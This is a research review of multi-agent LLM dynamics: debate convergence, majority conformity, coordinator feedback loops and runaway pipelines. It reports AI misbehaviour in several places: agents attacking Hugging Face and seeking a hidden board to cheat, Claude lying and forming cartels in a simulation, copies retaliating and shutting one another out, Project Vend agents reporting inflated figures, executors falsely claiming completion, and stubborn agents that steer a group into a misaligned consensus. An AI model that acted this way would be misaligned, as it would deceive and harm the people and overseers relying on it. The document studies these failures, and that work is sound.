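On the stricter measure, only Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku exceed 1. The other models may still have distinguishable regions, because W(A) sums variation across all 384 dimensions and two groups can differ clearly in just a few. Ko and Geiping's silhouette analysis gives some support for this. A silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when points lie closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. Grouping the endpoints by model gave 0.066, which is weak, but random relabelling rarely produced a score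 that high (p < 0.001). Grouping by topic gave −0.032, but subtracting the topic averages had already removed most of any topic clustering.

The last column shows that for five of the eight models, debates on different topics moved apart, whereas a fixed point that drew in every debate would have brought them together. Each model's debates seem to end in a recognisable region, but the region is broad, and the topic still affects where in it a debate ends. Ko and Geiping found a similar overall layout when they repeated the analysis with a different embedding model.

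### How far one model moves another

For debates between different models, Ko and Geiping use the self-play endpoints as reference points. On a given topic, let s(A) and s(B) be the endpoints of the two models' self-play debates, and let m(A) and m(B) be their endpoints when they debate each other. Pair contraction measures how much closer together they finish:

C = 1 − |m(A) − m(B)| / |s(A) − s(B)|

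Partnerward pull measures how far A has moved towards B's self-play endpoint:

α(A|B) = (m(A) − s(A)) · (s(B) − s(A)) / |s(B) − s(A)|²

The dot product keeps only the movement along the line between the two self-play endpoints. A pull of 0 means no movement towards the partner, and a pull of 1 means that A has moved the full distance. The dominance of A over B is the difference between the two pulls:

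Δ(A over B) = α(B|A) − α(A|B)

For example, suppose A's self-play endpoint is at (0, 0) and B's is at (10, 0), and A finishes their joint debate at (3, 4) and B at (4, 4). A has moved 3 of the 10 units towards B, so its pull is 0.3. B has moved 6 units towards A, so its pull is 0.6, and A's dominance is 0.3. Their endpoints are now 1 unit apart instead of 10, a contraction of 90%. Both have also moved 4 units sideways, which neither pull measures.

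The mean contraction across 17 pairs was 23.6%. Grok 4.1 with Qwen 3.5 is listed twice, so there are 16 distinct pairings. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano contracted most, by 68.0%. Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash finished about as far apart as in self-play, with a contraction of −1.3%.

Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull, at 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, at 0.665. GPT-4.1 nano debated only one other model, GPT-4o mini, so its figure is weak evidence of how it would respond to other partners. Haiku debated five models and was clearly dominant over four of them, with scores from 0.263 against Grok 4.1 to 0.538 against Nemotron. Its score against Qwen 3.5 was only 0.042, with a confidence interval that included zero.

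One model can dominate another without the two ending up alike. Nemotron moved much further towards Haiku than Haiku did towards Nemotron, yet their contraction was only 4.0%. Sideways movement accounts for some of the remaining distance. Across all the debates, it averaged 0.817 of the distance between the self-play endpoints, but most of this was ordinary variation between topics, since Ko and Geiping still got 0.752 when they substituted a model's self-play endpoint from another topic.

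They report no similar baseline for the pull, although chance would produce some pull even if the partner had no influence. A model's self-play endpoint varies from run to run. If it happens to fall unusually far from the partner's, the model's next endpoint will probably be closer, and the formula counts that as movement towards the partner. This effect should be strongest for models whose endpoints vary most. Haiku's endpoints are widely spread, so this effect probably doesn't explain its low pull.

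The movement also shows up in what the models write. Ko and Geiping had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, rate each response for traits such as flattery and rebuttal. Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model, with a self-play score of 0.331 compared with 0.116 for Qwen 3.5. Its partners also did this more when debating Haiku than when debating copies of themselves. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 increased their partners' flattery the most.

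### Abandoning an assigned role

The debaters had instructions to disagree, but they disagreed less as the conversation went on. Ko and Geiping's agreement score, which runs from −1 to 1, rose from 0.279 in the opening turns to 0.688 in the last three. The share of rebuttals fell from 0.157 to 0.061, and hedging fell from 0.387 to 0.098.

After each turn, the debaters also rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with six statements about the topic. In debates between different models, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral answers whichever side they were assigned. GPT models told to oppose a proposal sometimes became more supportive of it, while Grok 4.1 remained strongly supportive throughout. The questionnaire measures only stated opinions, which may not reflect what a model would do in a task.

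Ko and Geiping also cite Li and colleagues, who introduced a framework for role-playing conversations between models in 2023 and documented "role-flipping", where the agents swap roles. In a pipeline, a worker could start issuing instructions, or a reviewer could start defending the work it should be criticising. We can't estimate how often this happens in pipelines from debates about school uniforms.

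### Reach, stay and return

The evidence that different starting points lead to the same state is fairly good, though some of it is narrower than it looks. Anthropic's 200 conversations per model all began with versions of one instruction, so they mainly test the effect of random sampling. The rate in safety tests was lower, at 13%, but those tests had much more varied starting points. Maiti and colleagues also used widely varied openings, and their conversations had repetition in common, but the repeated phrases differed.

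Short conversations provide less evidence about whether a pair of models stays in a pattern. A pair with a 3% chance of leaving on each turn would still have a 74% chance of staying for ten turns in a row, so one ten-turn stretch without an exit is weak evidence. Many short stretches together are more informative. If 35 loops each lasted ten turns without an exit, the chance of leaving would probably be below 1% per turn. That calculation requires the start and end of every loop, and most published results give only the final state.

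None of these experiments properly tests whether a conversation returns to its earlier pattern after a disturbance. Ko and Geiping repeated debates with new random seeds from the first turn, which does not show that a debate would recover from a disturbance at turn 20. The ban on system design for GPT-5.2 also applied from the start. Sonnet's remark about being in a loop with Grok came partway through, but it was a single uncontrolled event.

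A suitable experiment would introduce a new topic once a conversation had settled, then check whether the old pattern appeared sooner than in a fresh conversation on that topic. Repeating the run without the messages from before the topic change would show whether the pattern returned because of those messages or because of the models' general tendencies.

### Why conversations end where they do

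Scott Alexander's essay *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2025) attributes the state to a small bias that grows through feedback. It compares this to ChatGPT reproducing a picture hundreds of times, each time from its previous attempt. Slight changes accumulate until the people become grotesque racial caricatures. The essay suggests that Claude has a similarly slight tendency towards spiritual topics, which gets a little stronger each time one copy replies to the other.

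A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that spiritual language makes up 1% of the first message, and that each reply contains 1.1 times as much as the message before it. The share reaches 17% after 30 replies and 97% after 48. If a task also cuts the share by 10% at each step, the multiplier becomes 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and the language slowly fades. A small difference in how much a task reduces the share at each step could therefore determine whether spiritual language takes over the conversation.

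Claude Opus 4's conversations fit this account because they moved through stages gradually and didn't reach the spiritual stage when the copies could stop early. But not every bias keeps growing, since each model's opinions levelled off at a characteristic strength instead of becoming steadily more extreme when Ko and Geiping gave debaters neutral roles. Mythos Preview's stories grew more elaborate even when the user sent only "hi", so growth doesn't always require a partner that returns the same bias.

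Amplification does not explain why Claude in particular drifts towards spirituality. The essay attributes this to training for friendliness, compassion and curiosity, which it says produced an assistant character that is "kind of a hippie". Newer Claude models end in different states under similar instructions, which supports a role for training. This does not show which part of training was responsible, and Anthropic says it did not intentionally train Claude Opus 4 to behave this way. The open-ended prompts may also have helped bring out this side of the character. Lu and colleagues found that questions about a model's own processes tend to move it away from its default assistant behaviour, and many of these conversations began with such questions.

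The researcher behind the February experiment suggested instead that long self-conversations take a model so far from its usual inputs that it falls back on patterns from before its assistant training. The base models in Maiti and colleagues' study repeated themselves, so assistant training isn't necessary for repetition. The early Olmo checkpoints, which resemble base models, also repeated themselves heavily. But exact paragraph cycles became more common as fine-tuning went on, and the meditative endings appeared late in reinforcement learning. A simple return to earlier patterns would not produce that order, nor would it readily explain Mythos Preview's coherent discussions of how to end a conversation.

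These explanations can all be partly right. Feedback could strengthen a tendency that assistant training created, while exact repetition could come from the model's earlier training to continue text. Testing them separately would require running conversations from the same openings with the base and assistant versions of one model, enough times to compare how they end. The Olmo checkpoints come closest, but with only five conversations at each stage, a change from one checkpoint to the next could easily be chance.

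## Why groups of agents built on one model converge

A pipeline may run dozens of agents at once, often all on the same model. These agents can converge through a shared tendency, where each independently makes the same choice because the same model is reading similar text. They can also converge through copying, where agents see what others have chosen and follow them. Hiding the agents' choices from one another prevents copying but leaves shared tendencies in place, so it can show which is causing the convergence. Most of the evidence comes from simulations and controlled experiments, not from working pipelines.

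### The same choice without contact

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives several examples of shared tendencies. In one experiment, 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Copying within a run can't explain why the same title appeared in different runs.

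Identical choices cause more trouble when agents share a resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they started programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. Sending requests more often might help a single agent, but it blocks the queue when every agent does it.

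Agents can make similar choices even when they are able to communicate. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile its own source code. The agents could have discussed their plans, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

Agents built on one model don't always converge. In another experiment, Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt and a shared forum, and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. According to Anthropic, agents differ only in their model, their surrounding software and their context. These agents had the same model and prompt, so their specialisations probably came from what each one read and did along the way.

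### The majority force

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied copying by removing every other reason to agree. Each group of agents started evenly split between two options. At each step, the software picked one agent at random, showed it the current choices of all the others, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps, no instruction to agree, and no reward for agreeing.

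The options were the meaningless letters k and z, which the software swapped at random between steps to cancel any preference for one letter. With "yes" and "no" as the options, models strongly preferred "yes", and swapping could not cancel that preference.

Let m be the number of agents supporting the first option minus the number supporting the second, divided by the size of the group. An even split gives m = 0, and a unanimous group gives 1 or −1. For most models, the probability that an agent chooses the first option was close to

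P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β is the majority force. At β = 0, the agent chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably it follows the majority.

Suppose 30 of 50 agents support the first option, so m = 0.2. With β = 1, the next agent chooses that option with probability 0.599, slightly less than its current share of 0.6, so the majority tends to shrink. With β = 2, the probability is 0.69, and the majority tends to grow. The threshold is β = 1, because tanh(βm) is close to βm when m is small. Below the threshold, the group keeps fluctuating around an even split, while above it the group moves towards one of two lopsided states, which satisfy m = tanh(βm). With β = 2, about 98% of agents end up on one side.

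Larger groups need a stronger force, β, to reach full agreement. In a unanimous group of N agents, each update produces a dissenter with probability about e^(−2β), so N updates produce about N × e^(−2β) dissenters. This number falls below one when β exceeds ½ ln N. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from the size of random fluctuations. The threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Above it, even large groups agree quickly, while below it the expected wait for agreement grows exponentially with group size.

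For most models, β also falls as groups get larger, which gives each model a critical group size.

| Model | Group size beyond which full agreement becomes unlikely |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000, the largest size tested |

Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning, generally kept agreeing in larger groups. All the models in this experiment are at least two years old.

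The study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that every model followed the same law, but in the earlier preprint GPT-3.5 Turbo was an exception and tended to go against small majorities. He also said the results show only a basic ingredient of cooperation, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

### When the majority overrides a preference

Most real choices have some meaning, and models often prefer one option. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, added this preference to the formula as a bias, h:

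P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

A positive bias h favours the first option. When the bias is small compared with the majority force, a group can get stuck on the option its model is biased against. For example, with β = 2 and h = 0.1, the equation m = tanh[β(m + h)] has stable solutions at about 0.97 and −0.93. The tipping point between them is about −0.20, so a group of 50 tends to move towards the disfavoured option if more than 30 agents start there. If h is above about 0.27, the lower solution disappears, and the group moves to the favoured option wherever it starts.

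Simulations with 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B followed this pattern. The agents chose between supporting "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". From an even split, they consistently moved towards self-identification. When 35 agents started out supporting biological sex classification, some runs ended on each side, and when 45 did, virtually every run ended with that position. But when the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the group always moved towards renewable energy.

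De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. Both outcomes were stable for over 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, 60% with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT. They call the disfavoured outcome "misaligned", meaning only that it differs from the one the group reaches when it starts evenly split.

They then added agents that never changed their opinion. When 35 of these joined 50 ordinary agents, the group switched to the disfavoured side of the gender question and stayed there after the 35 were removed. On the energy question, even 225 of these agents had no lasting effect. The paper's abstract mentions "small numbers" of adversarial agents, but the 35 made up 41% of the combined group.

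Agents can also converge when they see only one partner at a time. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that met in random pairs and each chose one of two words. Agents gained points if their words matched and lost points otherwise, and each remembered its last five meetings. To simulate large groups with less computation, they recorded a model's probability of choosing each word given every possible memory, then sampled the agents' choices from those probabilities.

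Nearly all groups reached agreement, and the choices of larger groups were more predictable. A single GPT-4o agent had no clear preference between "White" and "African", but groups of 3 settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of 10 in 72%, groups of 100 in 98%, and groups of 1,000 in essentially all runs. Groups could also reverse the preference of single agents. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay".

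The effect of group size depends on what the agents see. In the simulations with letters, where each agent saw the whole group, agreement became harder for most models as the group grew. When agents met in pairs, large groups agreed more reliably on the same word. In both arrangements, copying brings a group to agreement, while the model's tendencies influence which option it agrees on. Two groups may therefore reach the same answer without contact, so rerunning a pipeline is a weak check on its result.

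Shared tendencies and copying are hard to separate outside simulations. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), discusses OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Some of them gave their peers' participation as a reason to continue, which suggests copying. However, Anderson notes that agents were unlikely to find the group's hidden message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. A shared tendency may have brought them there, and copying may then have strengthened it.

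### Facts that only one agent holds

Copying does the most harm when the majority is wrong and one agent has information that shows why. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts available to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while facts available only to individual agents showed that the other was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

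Across 400 trials per model, a majority of agents chose the right option in about 85% of trials with Claude Mythos 5, but in 17–36% with the other models. Ties do not count as a majority, so four agents voting at random would succeed in 5 of 16 trials, or 31%. Most models therefore did little better than random voting, or worse. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the difficulty came from combining the information.

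Anthropic compares this with human groups, in which people often don't mention facts that only they know, or stop pressing them once a consensus forms. The success rates alone don't show how often each happened, or distinguish copying from the effect of the shared facts, which would have pushed each agent towards the wrong option even without a discussion.

### Escalation between copies with conflicting goals

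Copies of one model can also behave alike while working against each other. Anthropic asked three copies to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model it tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They retaliated, and the retaliation tended to escalate.

Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time, and sorted the runs into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one stopped taking part, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The fourth group was the runs that never settled.

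Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs. According to *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's summary of the study, Claude Sonnet 5 had the next-highest truce rate. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours.

Newer models still entered the cycle but were better at leaving it. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then reversed its actions and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at cooperating, and can take forceful action more quickly.

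Training may explain part of the improvement. A LessWrong post about the study, also titled *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, raises the question of whether the cooperation emerged by itself or Anthropic trained for it. According to Anderson, training did affect how Claude treated other agents in a simulated business competition. Claude lied to rivals and formed illegal cartels, but this behaviour disappeared when Anthropic removed certain training from Opus 4.8.

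### Which results are attractor states

The simulated opinion groups are the clearest attractor states described so far. They reach agreement from different starting splits and stay there after outside pressure ends, so they pass the reach and stay tests. The results are also relevant to the return test because the agents have no memory, so a group that starts with 45 of 50 agents on one side is in the same position as a unanimous group after five agents have switched. On the gender question, nearly all such groups ended up on the disfavoured side, while groups that started from an even split consistently settled on the other side.

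Flint and colleagues reached a similar conclusion mathematically. For most combinations of model and word pair, agreement on at least one of the two words was stable against small disturbances, and for some combinations agreement on either word was stable. The simulations with letters are weaker evidence about whether agreement lasts, because they stopped once the group agreed. None of these groups had a task to advance, so "degenerate" does not apply to them.

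The shared branch name and story title are examples of similar behaviour rather than attractor states, because each was a single choice with no continuing pattern for the agents to stay in. The wrong votes were also single decisions, although the discussions before them may have settled early.

The job queue contained a loop that was degenerate for most of the agents' requests. Anthropic gives figures for only one run and does not report trying to interrupt the loop, so we can't tell whether it was an attractor state. The conflicts more closely resemble an attractor state, because copies of the same model escalated in run after run, and some runs with older models were still unsettled after four hours. But all these runs began from one scenario, and Anthropic did not test whether a conflict would resume after an interruption. For Mythos 5, escalation was usually temporary.

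### How much ten agreeing workers prove

A coordinator that asks ten workers the same question may treat their agreement as strong evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how many of their errors they share. Suppose each question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand. On 10% of questions, the model's shared tendency leads every worker to the wrong answer. On the other 90%, each worker is right 99% of the time, independently of the others.

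A single worker is then right with probability 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. All ten workers give the right answer with probability 0.9 × 0.99^10 = 0.814, and all ten give the wrong one with probability almost exactly 0.1. If they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.814/0.914, which is also about 89%, so a unanimous answer from ten workers is no more reliable than one worker's answer. If workers with the same accuracy made entirely independent errors, the odds that a unanimous answer was right would be more than a billion to one.

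Agreement can be even less informative when later workers repeat the first answer without checking it. A coordinator can prevent this by collecting every answer before sharing any of them. That doesn't remove shared errors, however, and workers that never exchange information can't combine facts that only one of them has. One compromise is to have each worker submit its answer and evidence first, then let them discuss both. To catch shared errors, the coordinator needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a test of the finished work or a reviewer that doesn't make the same mistakes.

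## How a coordinator comes to repeat itself

Much of what a coordinator reads follows from its own earlier decisions. It wrote the plan, its assignments shaped the workers' reports, and the reviewer comments on work it ordered. The reports and comments can therefore seem to confirm the coordinator's mistaken ideas. Most of the evidence comes from developers' uncontrolled case reports on their own working pipelines. In these reports, a developer noticed a problem, often changed several things at once, and saw the problem shrink or disappear.

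### Where feedback enters the cycle

When a coordinator writes a new plan, the old one is usually in its context window. Models tend to copy text they have already seen, so an item can survive from plan to plan even if no new evidence supports it. A detailed plan can also lock in a mistake. Cursor tried a version of its pipeline in which a planner laid out the whole approach before any work began. *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin's follow-up to the January post, reports that some agents then went in unproductive directions and couldn't correct themselves until the next cycle.

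Workers usually see little of the project beyond their assignment, so they tend to describe the problem as the assignment did. A worker told to fix a rounding error will look for one and report on rounding, even if rounding was not the problem. In Anthropic's research system, as the company described it in 2025, the coordinator waited for each set of workers to finish and could not redirect them while they worked. A wrong premise in an assignment therefore went uncorrected at least until the workers reported back.

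When a reviewer rejects work, it usually attaches demands, and the coordinator puts them in the next assignment. After several rounds, satisfying the reviewer can replace the user's request as the goal. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes this in a Google DeepMind pipeline for mathematical research. When an agent could not repair a flawed argument, its revisions sometimes left errors that the reviewers could no longer find. The paper calls this "false consensus" and says it is relatively rare.

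Finally, a run continues until some rule ends it. If the rule is "continue until the task is complete", the run never ends when the task is impossible or the agents can't recognise that they have completed it. Early agents in Anthropic's research system kept working after they had enough results, and some searched endlessly for sources that did not exist.

### A failing test over five cycles

Suppose a user asks a pipeline to get a shop's software ready for release. One test fails because a refund that should be $42.00 comes out as $41.58. A settings file still deducts a 1% handling fee that the shop has abolished, but the coordinator guesses that the cause is a rounding error.

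Each cycle uses a new worker, which can edit only the refund code. The worker runs the test, improves the rounding, and reports that the test is "nearly fixed". The reviewer reads the report and the changes but does not run the test.

| Cycle | The coordinator sees | The worker sees | The reviewer sees | Plan items done at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's request and the result, $41.58 | "Fix the rounding error", the refund code and $41.58 | Tidier rounding code and "nearly fixed" | 0 of 1 |
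| 2 | Its plan, one "nearly fixed" and a request for more rounding tests | "Finish the rounding fix and add tests", the code and $41.58 | Six new tests, all passing, and "nearly fixed" | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | A longer plan, two "nearly fixed" and a request to document the rounding rules | "Finish the rounding fix and document the rules", the code and $41.58 | A page of documentation and "nearly fixed" | 4 of 5 |
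| 4 | A longer plan, three "nearly fixed" and a request to put all rounding in one function | "Finish the rounding fix and combine the functions", the code and $41.58 | One shared function and "nearly fixed" | 6 of 7 |
| 5 | A longer plan, four "nearly fixed" and a request to check other currencies | "Finish the rounding fix and check other currencies", the code and $41.58 | Checks for five currencies and "nearly fixed" | 8 of 9 |

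In each cycle after the first, the coordinator adds two items: the reviewer's latest request and a check that the earlier work still holds. The workers complete both. After n cycles, 2(n − 1) of the 2n − 1 items are done, so the completed share approaches 100% as n grows, even though the refund is still wrong.

Each agent's behaviour is fairly reasonable given what it sees. The fifth worker sees $41.58 but doesn't know that four others ended with the same number. The coordinator knows about the four attempts but has not seen the number since the first cycle, because the reports replaced it with "nearly fixed".

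The coordinator should be losing confidence in its diagnosis. Suppose it was initially 80% sure that rounding was the cause, and that a worker would fix a real rounding error half the time. After n failed attempts, the probability that rounding is the cause is

0.8 × 0.5^n / (0.8 × 0.5^n + 0.2)

which is 50% after two failures and 11% after five. The chance that the next worker succeeds has fallen from 40% to about 6%. The words "nearly fixed" should not change this calculation if workers write them whether or not rounding is the cause. A coordinator that treats them as progress will instead expect each new attempt to be more promising than the last.

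One remedy is for the harness to run the test after every cycle and show the coordinator the result, since five identical values would be strong evidence that the work isn't helping. The coordinator could also ask a worker to find the cause of the failure, giving it access to every file without mentioning rounding. Restarting the coordinator with an empty context window might help less, because the new coordinator would find a codebase full of rounding tests and documentation that suggest the same wrong diagnosis.

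### A manager and a shopkeeper that talked all night

The closest published case of a coordinator in a degenerate pattern comes from the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). In this experiment, an agent called Claudius ran small shops in Anthropic's offices, with real customers and money. Anthropic added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, to set sales targets and approve financial decisions. Both agents ran on the same model, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius had to report to Cash in a messaging channel set up for the agents.

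Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two agents had been chatting all night and moved on to "eternal transcendence". In the exchange Anthropic published, Cash announced an "ultimate final achievement" after 12 hours and 47 minutes, with revenue of $527 and an "infinite pipeline" across four continents. Claudius repeated Cash's phrase "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" three times in its reply, along with the duration, the revenue and the continents. The agents supplied these figures themselves, and the shops were in only three cities on two continents.

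In this exchange, the worker's report mostly repeated the coordinator's words. Both agents kept declaring the conversation finished, much like the copies of Claude Mythos Preview that could not conclude their self-conversations. Most of the language was about revenue, targets and completion, so the business task still influenced what the agents wrote, but it did not keep them working on it.

Anthropic compares the pattern to the "spiritual bliss" state. The pattern occurred more than once and lasted for hours, which is some evidence that it meets the reach and stay tests, but Anthropic doesn't say on how many nights it happened. "More aggressive prompting" eventually stopped it. Anthropic doesn't give the wording of the new prompts or describe any attempt to restart the pattern.

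The model itself probably contributed, since Claude Sonnet 4's conversations with itself often turned to consciousness. The harness may have contributed too, by giving the agents a channel that stayed open overnight, when presumably few customers interrupted them. Copies of Claude Opus 4 usually ended their conversations early when they had the option, so a way to close the channel might have prevented some of these overnight exchanges.

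Cash was also a weak check on Claudius's decisions. It refused over 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. After Cash's arrival, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic says Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because they were the same model. Requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering a customer had more effect than adding Cash. But Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same phase, so the effect of any one change is hard to isolate.

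### A coordinator with nine jobs

Cursor's browser project went through several designs, and Lin describes different failures in each. The first design was a single agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, which Lin repeatedly told to "keep going". The agent lost track of the work, got stuck on details, and often announced success far too early.

The next designs used many agents. Lin found that without a coordinator, agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and the work went on for long periods without progress. The agents also had to take turns updating a shared file, which cut the output of twenty agents to that of two or three. Cursor then separated the roles, with a planner to set out the work, an executor to assign it to workers, and a judge at the end of each cycle. This solved many of the problems, but each cycle had to wait for its slowest worker.

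To make the system more flexible, Cursor removed the planner and the judge, leaving one continuous executor in charge. To counter drift, it had agents rewrite their notes instead of adding to them, and summarise automatically when they reached their context limits. It also used prompts to remind them to reflect on their work and encourage them to challenge assumptions.

The executor still behaved badly. It paused at random, stopped running agents, did workers' tasks itself, and claimed to have finished too early. It also refused to create more than a few narrow tasks. Lin attributes this to overload, listing nine jobs that the executor had at once:

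- planning
- exploring the code
- research
- creating tasks
- checking on workers
- reviewing code
- editing code
- merging the results
- deciding whether the work was done

In the final design, a root planner writes no code and does not track which worker takes each task. It can give part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part further. Each worker sends back one handover with its results, its concerns and any departures from the assignment. This system ran for a week and made about 10 million tool calls without human intervention.

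Overload is a plausible explanation, but Lin's account does not separate it from other possible causes. The final design changed both how many jobs each agent had and how the work was divided, and Lin gives no failure rates for any version. The judge's role is also unclear. According to the January post, the combination of planners, workers, a judge and fresh starts solved most of the coordination problems, but the final design in the later post has no judge.

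Lin's comparisons suggest that model tendencies mattered too. GPT-5.2 was better at staying focused over long runs, while Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts. But Lin concludes that prompts mattered more than the model or the harness. For instance, an instruction to "generate many tasks" tended to produce only a few, while asking for 20 to 100 led to much more ambitious behaviour. The executor may therefore have refused to create more tasks partly because of how its prompt was worded.

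The harness clearly caused another repeated pattern. Cursor at first required completely correct code before every commit (a saved change). One small mistake could halt the whole system, and many agents would leave their own tasks and get in each other's way trying to fix it. When Cursor allowed a few errors to remain, other agents fixed them quickly and the error rate stayed low. In a later run, a major restructuring left the code badly broken, but the agents got it working again within a few days, which shows that a pipeline can recover from a bad state of the code.

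### Work that nothing brings to an end

Anthropic's research system had trouble matching the amount of work to the question. The developers found the causes by running the prompts and tools in a simulation and watching the agents step by step. They wrote explicit limits into the coordinator's prompt: one worker and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four workers with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and possibly more than ten workers for complex research.

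They also told the coordinator to give every worker an objective, a format for its results, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Anthropic reports that these changes reduced duplicated work and excessive effort, but gives no rates from before or after. Since better instructions helped, vague prompts explain these failures at least as well as a tendency to loop does. The agents may still have tended to over-search, and the limits may have kept this in check.

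The AI co-mathematician's instructions did define an ending, but its agents could not always reach it. A project coordinator divides the research into workstreams, each with its own coordinator. A workstream finishes only when every reviewer approves its written report. Zheng and colleagues found that this process could become an endless cycle of revisions and rejections, known as a "death spiral", in which the reasoning grew more hallucinated. Early users learned to recognise it and to trust the output less.

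Requiring unanimous approval makes such cycles more likely. If four reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of approving any draft, a report would need 16 rounds on average. The real reviewers remember earlier rounds, so their decisions are not independent, and a reviewer that has found a flaw nobody can fix may never approve. The models' disagreements also matter, and Zheng and colleagues say these persisted despite several attempts to reduce them. They don't report how often death spirals happened or how long they lasted.

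A workstream coordinator that cannot get approval can pass the problem to the project coordinator. The system then marks the work as unfinished and warns the user. For benchmark tests, where no user was available to help, Zheng and colleagues set a time limit of 24 or 48 hours. Most attempts finished well before then, but some on hard problems would have run past the limit.

These loops involve a workstream coordinator and its reviewers. Zheng and colleagues do not report that the project coordinator repeated itself or narrowed its ideas, and in one case the review process widened the search. The mathematician Marc Lackenby gave the system an open problem in group theory, and the project coordinator started one workstream to prove the claim and another to disprove it. A workstream coordinator was ready to stop with a partial result but changed direction when a reviewer noticed a way to prove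 the claim. Lackenby later fixed a gap that a reviewer had found in the resulting proof.

### Narrowing without a coordinator

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that the range of ideas narrowed in a system with no coordinator. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, looking for ways to train faults such as flattery out of smaller models. The copies shared a forum and a leaderboard, and each began a fresh session for every new idea.

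The agents still converged. Of the methods they proposed against flattery, 98% used the same basic technique, and for power-seeking the figure was 95%. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the published research that the agents read. On two of the ten faults, however, the agents switched to another technique about halfway through, once it performed better.

In a longer experiment, twelve agents worked for seven days on a model with 72 billion parameters. They found their best method 80 hours before the end, and none of the 112 later submissions, about half the total, improved on it. A leaderboard can't show whether the agents were repeating themselves or had reached the limit of what the rules allowed. All 12 submissions that scored higher than the winner broke a rule against refusing too many harmless requests.

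A coordinator could try to prevent convergence by assigning each worker a different direction. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier 2026 study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, comes closest to a controlled test of this. It compared two teams of nine agents looking for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The team whose members each began with a different direction kept a wider range of ideas, improved faster, and reached a better final result than the team without assigned directions, which quickly settled on a few approaches.

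Each condition had only one team, so chance could account for some of the difference. Chen and colleagues later gave five agents different directions written by human researchers and found no improvement. They used a newer model, a different task and a survey of existing methods, any of which could explain the different result. They also found no correlation between how varied a team's ideas were and how well it performed, so a narrower search does not always lead to worse results.

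### Harness faults and model tendencies

A fault in the harness can start a loop that the model then continues. In *Cursor AI Agent Gets Stuck in Diagnostic Loop Instead of Completing Tasks*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, a single agent kept investigating what was blocking its progress. According to a reply, some commands never returned a result because they were waiting for a password or other input that the agent couldn't provide. A time limit on commands would have removed the trigger. The loop also depended on the model's decision to keep investigating, and another model might have stopped and asked the user.

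The larger cases also have more than one plausible cause.

| Case | Length of run | Who noticed the pattern | What changed it | Does a poor harness explain it as well as a model tendency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend's exalted messages | All night, more than once | Anthropic staff, in the morning | Stronger prompts | Only partly; the channel stayed open, but the style matches Claude's self-conversations |
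| Cursor's continuous executor | Not reported for this version | Cursor's developers | Dividing its jobs among several agents | Probably, although models differed in how much they drifted |
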